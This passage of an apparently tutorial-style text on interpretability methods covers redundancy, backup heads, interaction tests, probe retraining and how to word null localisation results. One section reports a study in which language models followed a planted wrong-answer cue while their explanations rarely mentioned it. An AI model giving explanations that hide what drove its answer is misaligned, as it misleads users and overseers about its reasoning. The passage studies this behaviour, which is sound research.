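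| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flips the answer: median (range) | Flipped questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 (1–6) | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 2 (1–8) | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 2 (1–7) | 7 of 8 |

Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer, although Yavuz drew only one random set per question. A claim that "these 12 neurons" change the answer would be true for most of these questions but would usually include several times as many neurons as necessary. On many questions, a completely different subset would also change the answer.

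Additive effects, rather than backups, probably explain most of the last column. Strong interactions were rare, at 22 of the 2,112 pairs across the three models, and adding up single-neuron effects predicted the subset results well. When effects add up and the whole group's effect is more than twice what is needed to flip the answer, two halves of the group can each be enough. This is easiest when the starting margin is small. Non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the right answer led by less than 4 logits, and for 4 of the 13 on which it led by more. (Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data.) A report that counts flipped answers should therefore also give the starting margin, and preferably the graded effects.

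In another experiment, a group of neurons seems to have passed the usual checks because the model needed a nearly constant signal from them. Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B for the capitals of countries and selected 12 neurons by their effects under zero ablation. Zeroing them lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effect recurred on rephrased questions and on ten new ones. But replacing the neurons' values with their values from questions about other countries changed nothing. Their activations hardly varied between questions, typically by 0.12 around a magnitude of 2.53. There was no evidence that they carried information about particular capitals.

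Revealing this required a control matched on content, which used values from other questions of the same kind. Random controls could not have revealed it, because the selected neurons did matter more than random ones. Any test of a pair or group of heads should also include a content-matched control. If heads B and C supply a constant that the model needs on every prompt, zero-ablating both will have a large effect, but replacing their values with those from other name-completion prompts will have almost no effect.

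### When several locations work equally well

Sometimes too many locations pass a localisation test. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examined a claim that truthfulness in the language model Alpaca-7B depends on 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. The original method picked the heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones, then added a fixed vector to each. Editing these heads worked clearly better than editing random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which seems like good evidence for the claim.

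Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for a given set of heads. Editing the 16 chosen heads this way made the model about as truthful and informative as fine-tuning across all the heads did, but editing 16 random heads often worked just as well. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five of the edits matched fine-tuning across all the heads. The chosen heads had done better earlier largely because a weak edit happened to suit them.

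A trained edit brings new information into the model. Its success at a head shows that the head can be used to control truthfulness, not that the head contributed to truthfulness before the edit. Successful editing therefore can't make up for a failed localisation. A team with no passing head could probably still train an edit that works at some head, but it would learn very little about where the model normally handles truthfulness.

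Ablation can also give more than one answer, even though it involves no training. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) studied Mamba-2, a language model that carries a compressed summary of the text forward instead of attending to earlier tokens. A gate in each head controls how strongly a new token overwrites the summary, and some gates respond especially strongly to the token that marks the start of a text. Jiang and Zhang selected one set of heads by how specifically their gates responded to that token and another by how strongly their gates responded to it. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the two selections shared only 13 of 254 heads. The table shows how much more damage, in nats, ablating each set caused than ablating random sets of the same size.

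| Heads ablated | Damage just after the start of the text | Damage when predicting newlines |
|---|---|---|
| Specific set | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| Strong set | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| Specific set without the shared heads | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Strong set without the shared heads | −0.16 | 1.68 |

Either full set would pass as the only location. The last two rows test whether the 13 shared heads explain this. For newlines they don't, because ablating either set without them still does clear damage. Just after the start of the text, the strong set has no detectable effect once the shared heads are left out, so two lists can have very few heads in common and still get much of their effect from those heads. Jiang and Zhang recommend this check whenever two methods select different components, and it takes only two extra ablations.

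Groups of components can interact, just as single heads can. In the same model, Jiang and Zhang ablated the specific set together with another set, whose gates respond to two kinds of token. The joint ablation damaged newline prediction by 9.36 nats, which is 2.73 more than the sum of the damage from ablating each set separately (6.63). Just after the start of the text, the joint damage was smaller than the sum. An interaction therefore depends on the behaviour being scored as well as on the components, so a team that measures two behaviours has to measure the interaction separately for each.

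### Directions can be redundant too

If no attention head passes the localisation tests, a team may test directions in the activations instead. The team usually trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some variable from the activations, and then removes the direction the probe uses. If the model still does its task, the team concludes that the model did not need the variable.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a layer stores the same value $y$ in two coordinates, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first. Removing that direction leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read the value from the second coordinate, and so can the rest of the model.

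Jiang found this in practice in small models trained to track a changing state, such as whether a string of bits has so far contained an odd or even number of ones. In one Mamba model, a probe read the answer with an accuracy of 0.987. After Jiang removed that probe's direction, a newly trained probe scored 0.988. On this task and one other, removing the single direction reduced the models' accuracy by between 0 and 4.9%, which looks like a convincing null result.

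Jiang then removed directions one after another, training a new probe each time, until no probe could beat chance or 100 of the layer's 128 directions were gone. In nine of ten combinations of task and model type, accuracy above chance fell by 78–98%. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. The variable did affect accuracy, but the single-direction test had left it almost intact.

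The correction has limits. In many runs, the probes were still above chance after 100 directions had been removed, so the removal was incomplete. Linear probes also can't detect information stored in a nonlinear form. On a third task, removing 100 random directions badly damaged the model's performance, so only comparisons with fewer directions were useful. The stricter test can still give a credible null result. In one training run, removing 23 directions brought a fresh probe down to 0.514, where chance is 0.5, and the model lost no accuracy. This is decent evidence that the model did not need the variable in linear form at that layer, whereas a null result from removing one direction without retraining the probe would not be.

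### How many combinations to test

The 144 heads in the running example form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Whether a team can test them all depends heavily on the model. Gong and colleagues ablated every head of GPT-2 small in turn, on 48 prompts, in 2.9 seconds on one graphics processor. The same scan took 180 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B. If each combination takes as long to ablate as a single head, the times for testing all combinations are roughly as follows.

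| Combinations | GPT-2 small (144 heads) | Llama-3.1-8B (1,024 heads) |
|---|---|---|
| Single heads | 144: 3 seconds | 1,024: 3 minutes |
| Pairs | 10,296: 3.5 minutes | 523,776: 26 hours |
| Triples | 487,344: 2.7 hours | 178,433,024: about a year |

For a model with 144 heads, there is rarely a good reason not to test every pair of heads. Testing every subset is infeasible, since there are about 2 × 10⁴³ of them.

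The statistics are harder than the computing, because the winner's curse is worse with so many estimates. Even with no real interactions, independent errors of 0.10 logits would make the largest of the 10,296 estimates about 0.39 logits on average. The team should therefore measure its leading pairs again, as it did with heads B and C.

When testing every combination is too slow, the choice of sample depends on what the team wants to know. A random sample of pairs estimates how common large interactions are. If 300 random pairs show none, the 95% upper limit is about 1% of all pairs, so roughly 100 pairs could still have large interactions. The same sample is a poor way to find a particular pair, such as heads B and C, because it has only a 3% chance of including it.

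Larger random groups test more pairs at once. A set of 20 heads contains 190 pairs, and about 160 such sets give any particular pair a 95% chance of appearing together at least once. A particular triple needs about 1,280 sets. The team compares the damage from ablating each set with the sum of its single-head effects, then splits any set with a large excess to find the heads responsible. The random sets used as controls for the cumulative ablation curve can't be reused for this search, because they excluded the 20 top-ranked heads, including head B. Ablating a large set also does general damage, and interactions of opposite sign within the set can cancel, so the lack of an excess doesn't rule out interactions between its heads.

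Targeted scans are often the best use of limited compute. If the team ablates head B and then scans the other 143 heads, head C's effect rises from 0.04 to 0.85, which is easy to detect. Repeating the scan for every head amounts to testing all the pairs, but repeating it for a few suspected heads, or running it once with a suspected group ablated together, is practical even in a large model.

The team should check that its chosen method can find a backup. To do this, the team can plant an effect in one head as before, but make a second head supply the same vector whenever the first is ablated. Gong and colleagues ran a similar test in a simulation with 100 planted backups, where ranking by single effects gave a ROC-AUC of 0.42 and CoAx gave 0.90.

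Even ablating every pair of heads can miss a redundant mechanism. If three heads can each perform the task alone, ablating any one or two of them has no effect. Patching in single heads would detect this case, but not a mechanism that needs any two of four heads.

The report should state how many combinations of each size the team tested, how it chose them, and how large an interaction it could have detected. For example, it could begin with "We tested all 144 heads and all 10,296 pairs, and no triples". The report should also name the kinds of component that the combinations left out, because an MLP can act as a head's backup, and tests on pairs of heads would not reveal this.

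## Wording a conclusion that neither confirms nor refutes

In the running example, none of the 144 heads passed the tests. It doesn't follow that the behaviour is distributed, or that the mechanism the team was looking for, such as a head that copies the right name to the end of the sentence, is absent. Some readers will still draw one of these conclusions.

### How strong is the evidence from an empty list?

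A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{\Pr(\text{result} \mid H_1)}{\Pr(\text{result} \mid H_2)}$$

Multiplying the earlier odds of the two hypotheses by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 changes nothing.

Suppose that when a behaviour is distributed, the list of components that pass all four tests is empty 99% of the time. Under the alternative, three components each have all the roles that the tests are meant to detect. If the tests are independent, as in the earlier calculation, the probability that none of the three passes all four is $(1-p^4)^3$, where $p$ is the power of each test.

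| Power of each test | Chance of no passes with three real components | Ratio favouring distribution over three real components | Ratio favouring distribution over redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66% | 1.5 | about 1 |
| 80% | 21% | 4.8 | about 1 |
| 90% | 4.1% | 24 | about 1 |
| 95% | 0.64% | 155 | about 1 |

If a researcher initially thinks a behaviour is equally likely to be distributed across the model or to depend on three real components, finding that no component passes should raise their confidence that it is distributed from 50% to only 60% when each test has 60% power. With 95% power, the same result would justify 99.4% confidence.

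More power doesn't help to distinguish distribution from redundancy or from a mechanism located in the MLPs. The single-ablation effects of heads B and C, for example, would stay far below the threshold however many prompts the team ran. If distribution, redundancy and three real components each had a prior probability of one in three, an empty list at 95% power would raise both distribution and redundancy to just under 50%.

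The same calculation applies to the claim that the copying mechanism is absent. If it is, no head should pass, so the ratio favouring absence over three real copying heads is again between 1.5 and 155. But the ratio is about 1 when absence is compared with a distributed mechanism or with a copying head that has a backup, so an empty list doesn't help anyone choose between these three explanations.

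Even a ratio of 155 depends on how many real components the alternative assumes and how large their effects are. With one real component instead of three, the ratio would be 5.3. Based on the detection rates from the planted effects, it would be about 290 against three heads that each supply 0.6 logits, but only 1.2 against three that each supply 0.2.

In the running example, the four-test result provides no evidence, because the invalid replication test guaranteed an empty list whichever hypothesis was true. The team's evidence comes from its bounds and group experiments. For instance, ablating heads B and C together distinguishes redundancy from separate small contributions.

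### A study that stops at "not established"

In *What Would Falsify It?* (September 2026), Arshia Eftekharizadeh investigated whether a language model's explanation of an answer depends on what caused the answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions that began with a cue, a sentence reporting that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Across 2,116 questions, three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often because of the cue. Their explanations mentioned the cue less than 2% of the time for two of the models and 6.4% of the time for the third.

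A model might use the cue in its explanation without mentioning it, so Eftekharizadeh intervened on the models' activations. Eftekharizadeh scored each intervention by comparing runs where the cue named one wrong option with runs where it named another. A score of 1 means the intervention shifted the start of the explanation as far as changing the cue itself did. Eftekharizadeh looked for three kinds of evidence (attribution, transport and recoverability), each with its own control.

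Attribution means finding a small set of components that carries most of the effect. The 24 highest-ranked components had 2.42 times the effect of random components matched by layer and type. Eftekharizadeh had also set a power gate, a check on separate data that the measurement is precise enough to interpret. The effect had to be at least twice its spread, and the top components had to be at least twice as strong as random ones. The results were 0.57 and 1.85, which missed both thresholds. Without the gate, a weak concentration of effects could mean either that many components share the behaviour or that the measurement is too noisy to find the few that matter. The procedure had worked on a larger effect. When one model answered questions containing a different kind of cue, 24 of its 476 components recovered 91% of the cue's effect.

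Transport means copying activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This shifted the explanation by 0.194, and copying activations from a run whose cue named the other option shifted it by nearly as much, 0.189. If the activations had carried the identity of the cued option, the two shifts should have differed. The shift came from copying activations into the wrong positions in the text. After Eftekharizadeh corrected this, the difference between the two sources was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

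Recoverability means that a direction in the activations reveals which option the cue named. In four models, including one added later, such directions predicted the relevant differences in activations on new questions very well ($R^2$ of 0.94–0.97, where 1 is perfect). Eftekharizadeh then removed the activation's component along the direction, or replaced it with its value under the other cue. One control was a random direction drawn to match the spread of the activations. For the other, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels that recorded the cued option and repeated the whole fitting procedure. To pass, the real direction needed an effect clearly different from zero, and the control's effect had to be clearly less than half as large. (The control's effect also had to be small in absolute terms, which it always was.)

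| Model | Main effect of the real direction (95% interval) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Removal: 0.0000 (−0.0029 to 0.0030) | No effect detected |
| Qwen3-8B | Replacement: 0.00012 (0.00001 to 0.00022) | Detectable but negligible, and the controls made smaller changes |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Removal: 0.0028 (0.0022 to 0.0035) | Scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect |
| Llama-3.2-1B (added later) | Replacement: 0.00047 (0.00020 to 0.00075) | Pass, with two qualifications |

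The real direction in Llama-3.2-3B beat the random direction in all three repeats, so a study with only that control could have reported a success. The scrambled-label control showed that most of the effect did not depend on the cue's identity. This control changed the activations about as much as the real direction did, so a difference in strength doesn't explain the failure.

In Llama-3.2-1B, by contrast, replacement along the real direction changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled-label control did and about twelve times as much as the random one. Directions of equal length can produce edits of very different sizes, and the larger edit may explain the pass. The comparison also changed both which option the cue named and whether the cue agreed with the answer the model had to explain. Eftekharizadeh reported the pass with both qualifications and did not change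 the rule afterwards. An apparent success with removal in the same model had already disappeared on the test data, where the effect was −0.0006 with an interval that included zero, compared with 0.0018 on the data used to check the design.

Under Eftekharizadeh's rule, a failed control supports only a conclusion of "not established" for the pathway tested. The model might use other directions, a nonlinear code, coordinated changes across several positions, or components outside the tested set. The cue's words also remain in the prompt, so the model can access them while generating the explanation.

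"Not established" is accurate for all the failures, but it covers very different results. The attribution measurement was too weak to interpret, whereas on Qwen3-1.7B, removing the direction had at most about 0.3% of the effect of changing the cue. A report should give that bound, because it is much more informative than "not established" alone.

### When a hypothesis is refuted

One objection is that this rule protects hypotheses from refutation. There is always another pathway to test, so someone who believes in a copying head could dismiss every failed test.

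Results refute a hypothesis when it predicted an effect of a stated size and valid bounds exclude that effect. The prediction must specify the unit, the intervention and the prompts, and the test must be able to detect an effect of that size. Quirke's steering experiment on Qwen met these conditions, because the upper limit on the switching rate was well below the target Quirke had set in advance. Eftekharizadeh's transport result would also refute a prediction that the copied activations carry a tenth of the cue's effect, though only for those components in that model.

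In the running example, different hypotheses end up with different verdicts.

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head supplies most of the behaviour | Ablating one head removes more than 2.0 logits | Every head's effect is below 0.37 | Refuted for this ablation |
| 40 heads supply 0.1 logits each | Removing the top 20 costs 2.0 logits | It costs 2.9 | Doubtful, but the 2.9 needs an interval |
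| Heads B and C back each other up | Their joint effect far exceeds the sum | 0.90 against 0.09 | Supported |
| Three heads can each do the task alone | Only removing all three does damage | The team tested no triples | Untested |

Someone who still believes in a single dominant head after the first result can say that it has a backup. This is a new hypothesis. It predicts that removing the head and its backup together will greatly impair the model's performance, which the team can test. If the person won't name any intervention that should have an effect, the hypothesis remains unrefuted only because it makes no testable prediction.

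The refutation in the first row also depends on the ablation removing what the head contributes. It does not cover a hypothesis about the effect of patching the head in, which restored 0.50 logits for head A.

### When several null results agree

When null results agree, they can look like proof that a behaviour is distributed. Ihor Kendiukhov's *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (February 2026) includes ablations of Geneformer, a model of gene activity. Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of genes known to regulate other genes, and scored the model by how well its attention predicted which genes change when researchers suppress one gene. The intact model had an AUROC of 0.704, where chance is 0.5.

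| Heads ablated | Drop in score, top-ranked heads | Drop in score, random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000 | 0.0029 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.0071 |
| 50 | 0.0021 | 0.0002 |

None of the drops for top-ranked heads was significant. Making attention uniform in the top five or ten heads changed the score by at most 0.0004, and removing the MLPs in layers 13 to 15 did not change it at all. Kendiukhov interpreted the agreement between the three interventions as "distributed redundancy".

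This phrase combines two hypotheses that make different predictions: that all the heads contribute equally and their effects add up, and that the heads are redundant. Under the first, removing 50 heads would lower the score by about 0.03, or 15% of its margin above chance. No set of heads removed in the study lowered it by more than 0.0071, which fits redundancy better. But evidence for redundancy would require a larger group whose removal lowers the score substantially, and the study found none.

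The top-ranked heads might also be irrelevant to this score. That would fit the study's main finding that attention mostly reflects which genes are active together. A gene's variance alone, with an AUROC of 0.881, predicted the changes much better than attention did.

A third possibility is that some of the interventions could not have changed the score. The intact model's score matches the one the study reports for attention in layer 13. If the ablation experiments used that layer's attention, interventions later in the model could not affect the score. This would explain why removing the MLPs in layers 13 to 15, or all the heads in layer 14, left the score exactly unchanged, while removing the MLP in layer 8 lowered it by 0.0053. This explanation is inferred from the matching scores, but a team should rule it out before interpreting an exact zero. Kendiukhov checked that the interventions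 altered the model's internal activations and output, but that check can't rule it out because the changes could all occur after the point where the score is read.

The damage from removing random heads shows that the score can change, but this evidence is limited. Removing 50 random heads did far less damage than removing 20, which suggests that the result depends heavily on which heads are drawn. Kendiukhov also acknowledges that the study has no decisive positive control.

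All three explanations make the observed null results likely, so the likelihood ratios between them are probably close to 1. Using several interventions adds little, because they are all measured with the same score and would share any fault in it. The results do, however, put an upper bound on the drop in the score. The drop for the top 50 heads was 0.08 standard deviations across 280 suppressed genes, which implies a standard error of about 0.0016 and an upper bound of about 0.005. The data can therefore support the claim "Ablating the 50 top-ranked heads lowers this score by less than 0.005", provided the score could respond to those ablations.

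A month later, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested groups directly. It used sparse autoencoder features instead of heads and measured the activity of other features in a late layer. Across eight groups of three features, the joint effect of a pair averaged 0.74 of the sum of the separate effects, and the joint effect of all three averaged 0.59 within a single biological pathway. The joint effect exceeded the sum in only 7 of 5,000 cases.

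Kendiukhov also calls a joint effect below the sum of the separate effects redundancy, but heads B and C show the opposite pattern, with a joint effect ten times the sum. A joint effect below the sum suggests that the features' effects overlap, which also happens when a later computation needs both features. The follow-up is therefore evidence against strong backups within the tested groups, and it doesn't confirm that redundancy caused the null results for heads.

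The February study also covers a different model, scGPT. In 10 of 16 cases, the effects of single components did not add up to the total effect. Interactions therefore seem common in that model, but this analysis does not distinguish backups from components that depend on each other.

### How often claims go beyond the evidence

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi and colleagues examined the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers. They used three levels of evidence: a correlation, the average effect of an intervention, and a counterfactual about what would have happened on a particular input. They put claims that a mechanism is unique at the third level. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% used wording that implied a higher level than the method supported (95% interval about 44% to 63%). In a typical case, a paper described a patching result with "encodes"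 or "the circuit".

Overstatement was about as common in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space doesn't explain it. The rate falls to 47.0% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count. A language model did the original coding under human oversight, and seven models then repeated it with only moderate agreement. Joshi and colleagues measured how readers could interpret the words, and warn against citing the rate as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

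Verbs such as "encodes" are as risky in a negative result as in a positive one. "No head encodes the name" is a claim about what every head represents, which is broader than a claim about one intervention, such as "no head's ablation effect reaches 0.37 logits." "No head is necessary" is also ambiguous because it could refer to the average over prompts or to each prompt.

In a related audit, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) chose ten papers from four areas of the field and looked for identification assumptions, the conditions under which a measured effect supports a causal claim. None of the papers had a section setting out these assumptions, and none tested whether one of them could be false, although three included a partial sensitivity analysis. In a second sample of 30 papers, 19 to 26 treated a validation score,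 such as the size of a patching effect, as if it established the causal claim. The count depends on how strictly disagreements between the two coders are resolved.

Lin and Liu also report that none of the 30 papers had a section on assumptions. This is weak evidence, because the coders read only the abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, which would rarely reveal whether a paper had such a section. The result for the ten papers is more convincing, though only one person coded them and the sample was not random.

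Lin and Liu say the most important assumption behind a null ablation is that the ablation removes everything the model represents about the variable. If it doesn't, the null result can come from a distributed representation rather than the variable's absence. They want authors to number such assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it were false. A team that finds no head passing its tests could do this in a few sentences, stating that its bound depends on there being no backup heads and then reporting its tests of pairs of heads.

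Precise wording also lets readers compare studies. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism behind one behaviour. A third paper found that both were partly right but that differences in method made their results incomparable. Two papers that report "no head passed" can also have incomparable results if one used zero ablation and the other mean ablation.

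### A model results paragraph

The team in the running example could report its results like this:

> We tested all 144 attention heads on 100 held-out name-completion prompts. The total effect was 4.0 logits. Before looking at the data, we set pass thresholds of 0.40 logits for ablation and patching in, and 0.10 for specificity. Our full pipeline recovered 170 of 200 planted single-head effects of 0.6 logits, but only 14 of 200 effects of 0.2. No head passed all three valid tests. A fourth test, replication on rephrased prompts, was invalid because the model does not show the behaviour on them. Replacing any one head's output with its average over clean and corrupted prompts lowered the score by less than 0.37 logits (one-sided 95% bound for all heads jointly). Head A, which we selected on separate prompts, restored 0.50 logits when patched in (90% interval 0.42 to 0.58), but its specificity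 test was inconclusive. Replacing the outputs of 20 heads, ranked on separate prompts, with their outputs on corrupted prompts lowered the score by 2.9 logits, compared with an average of 0.3 for 200 random sets matched by layer. We also tested all pairs and remeasured the leading pair, heads B and C, on 400 fresh prompts. Ablating them lowered the score by 0.05 and 0.04 logits separately, and by 0.90 together. Under these ablations, no single head supplies most of the behaviour, but a group of 20 heads has a large effect and includes at least one head with a backup. We did not test triples, MLPs, neurons or directions. A compact mechanism in any of these could produce the same single-head results.

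The paragraph gives the detection rates before the failures, so readers know what the tests could have detected. It also states the replacement value for each ablation, because the single-head and group ablations used different values. The full table of effects, with an interval for every head, belongs in an appendix or a data file.

An abstract has room for only a sentence or two, which makes a misleading summary tempting:

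> No attention head is responsible for name completion, showing that the model has no copying head and that the behaviour is distributed.

"Responsible" hides the fact that head A restores 0.50 logits. None of the four tests examined what a head copies, so the team can't say that copying heads are absent. "Distributed" leaves out the redundant pair and the kinds of component that the team did not test. A better version is hardly any longer:

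> Ablating any single attention head removes less than 0.37 logits of the 4.0-logit effect, while ablating 20 heads together removes 2.9 logits. We did not test MLPs or backup groups of three or more heads.
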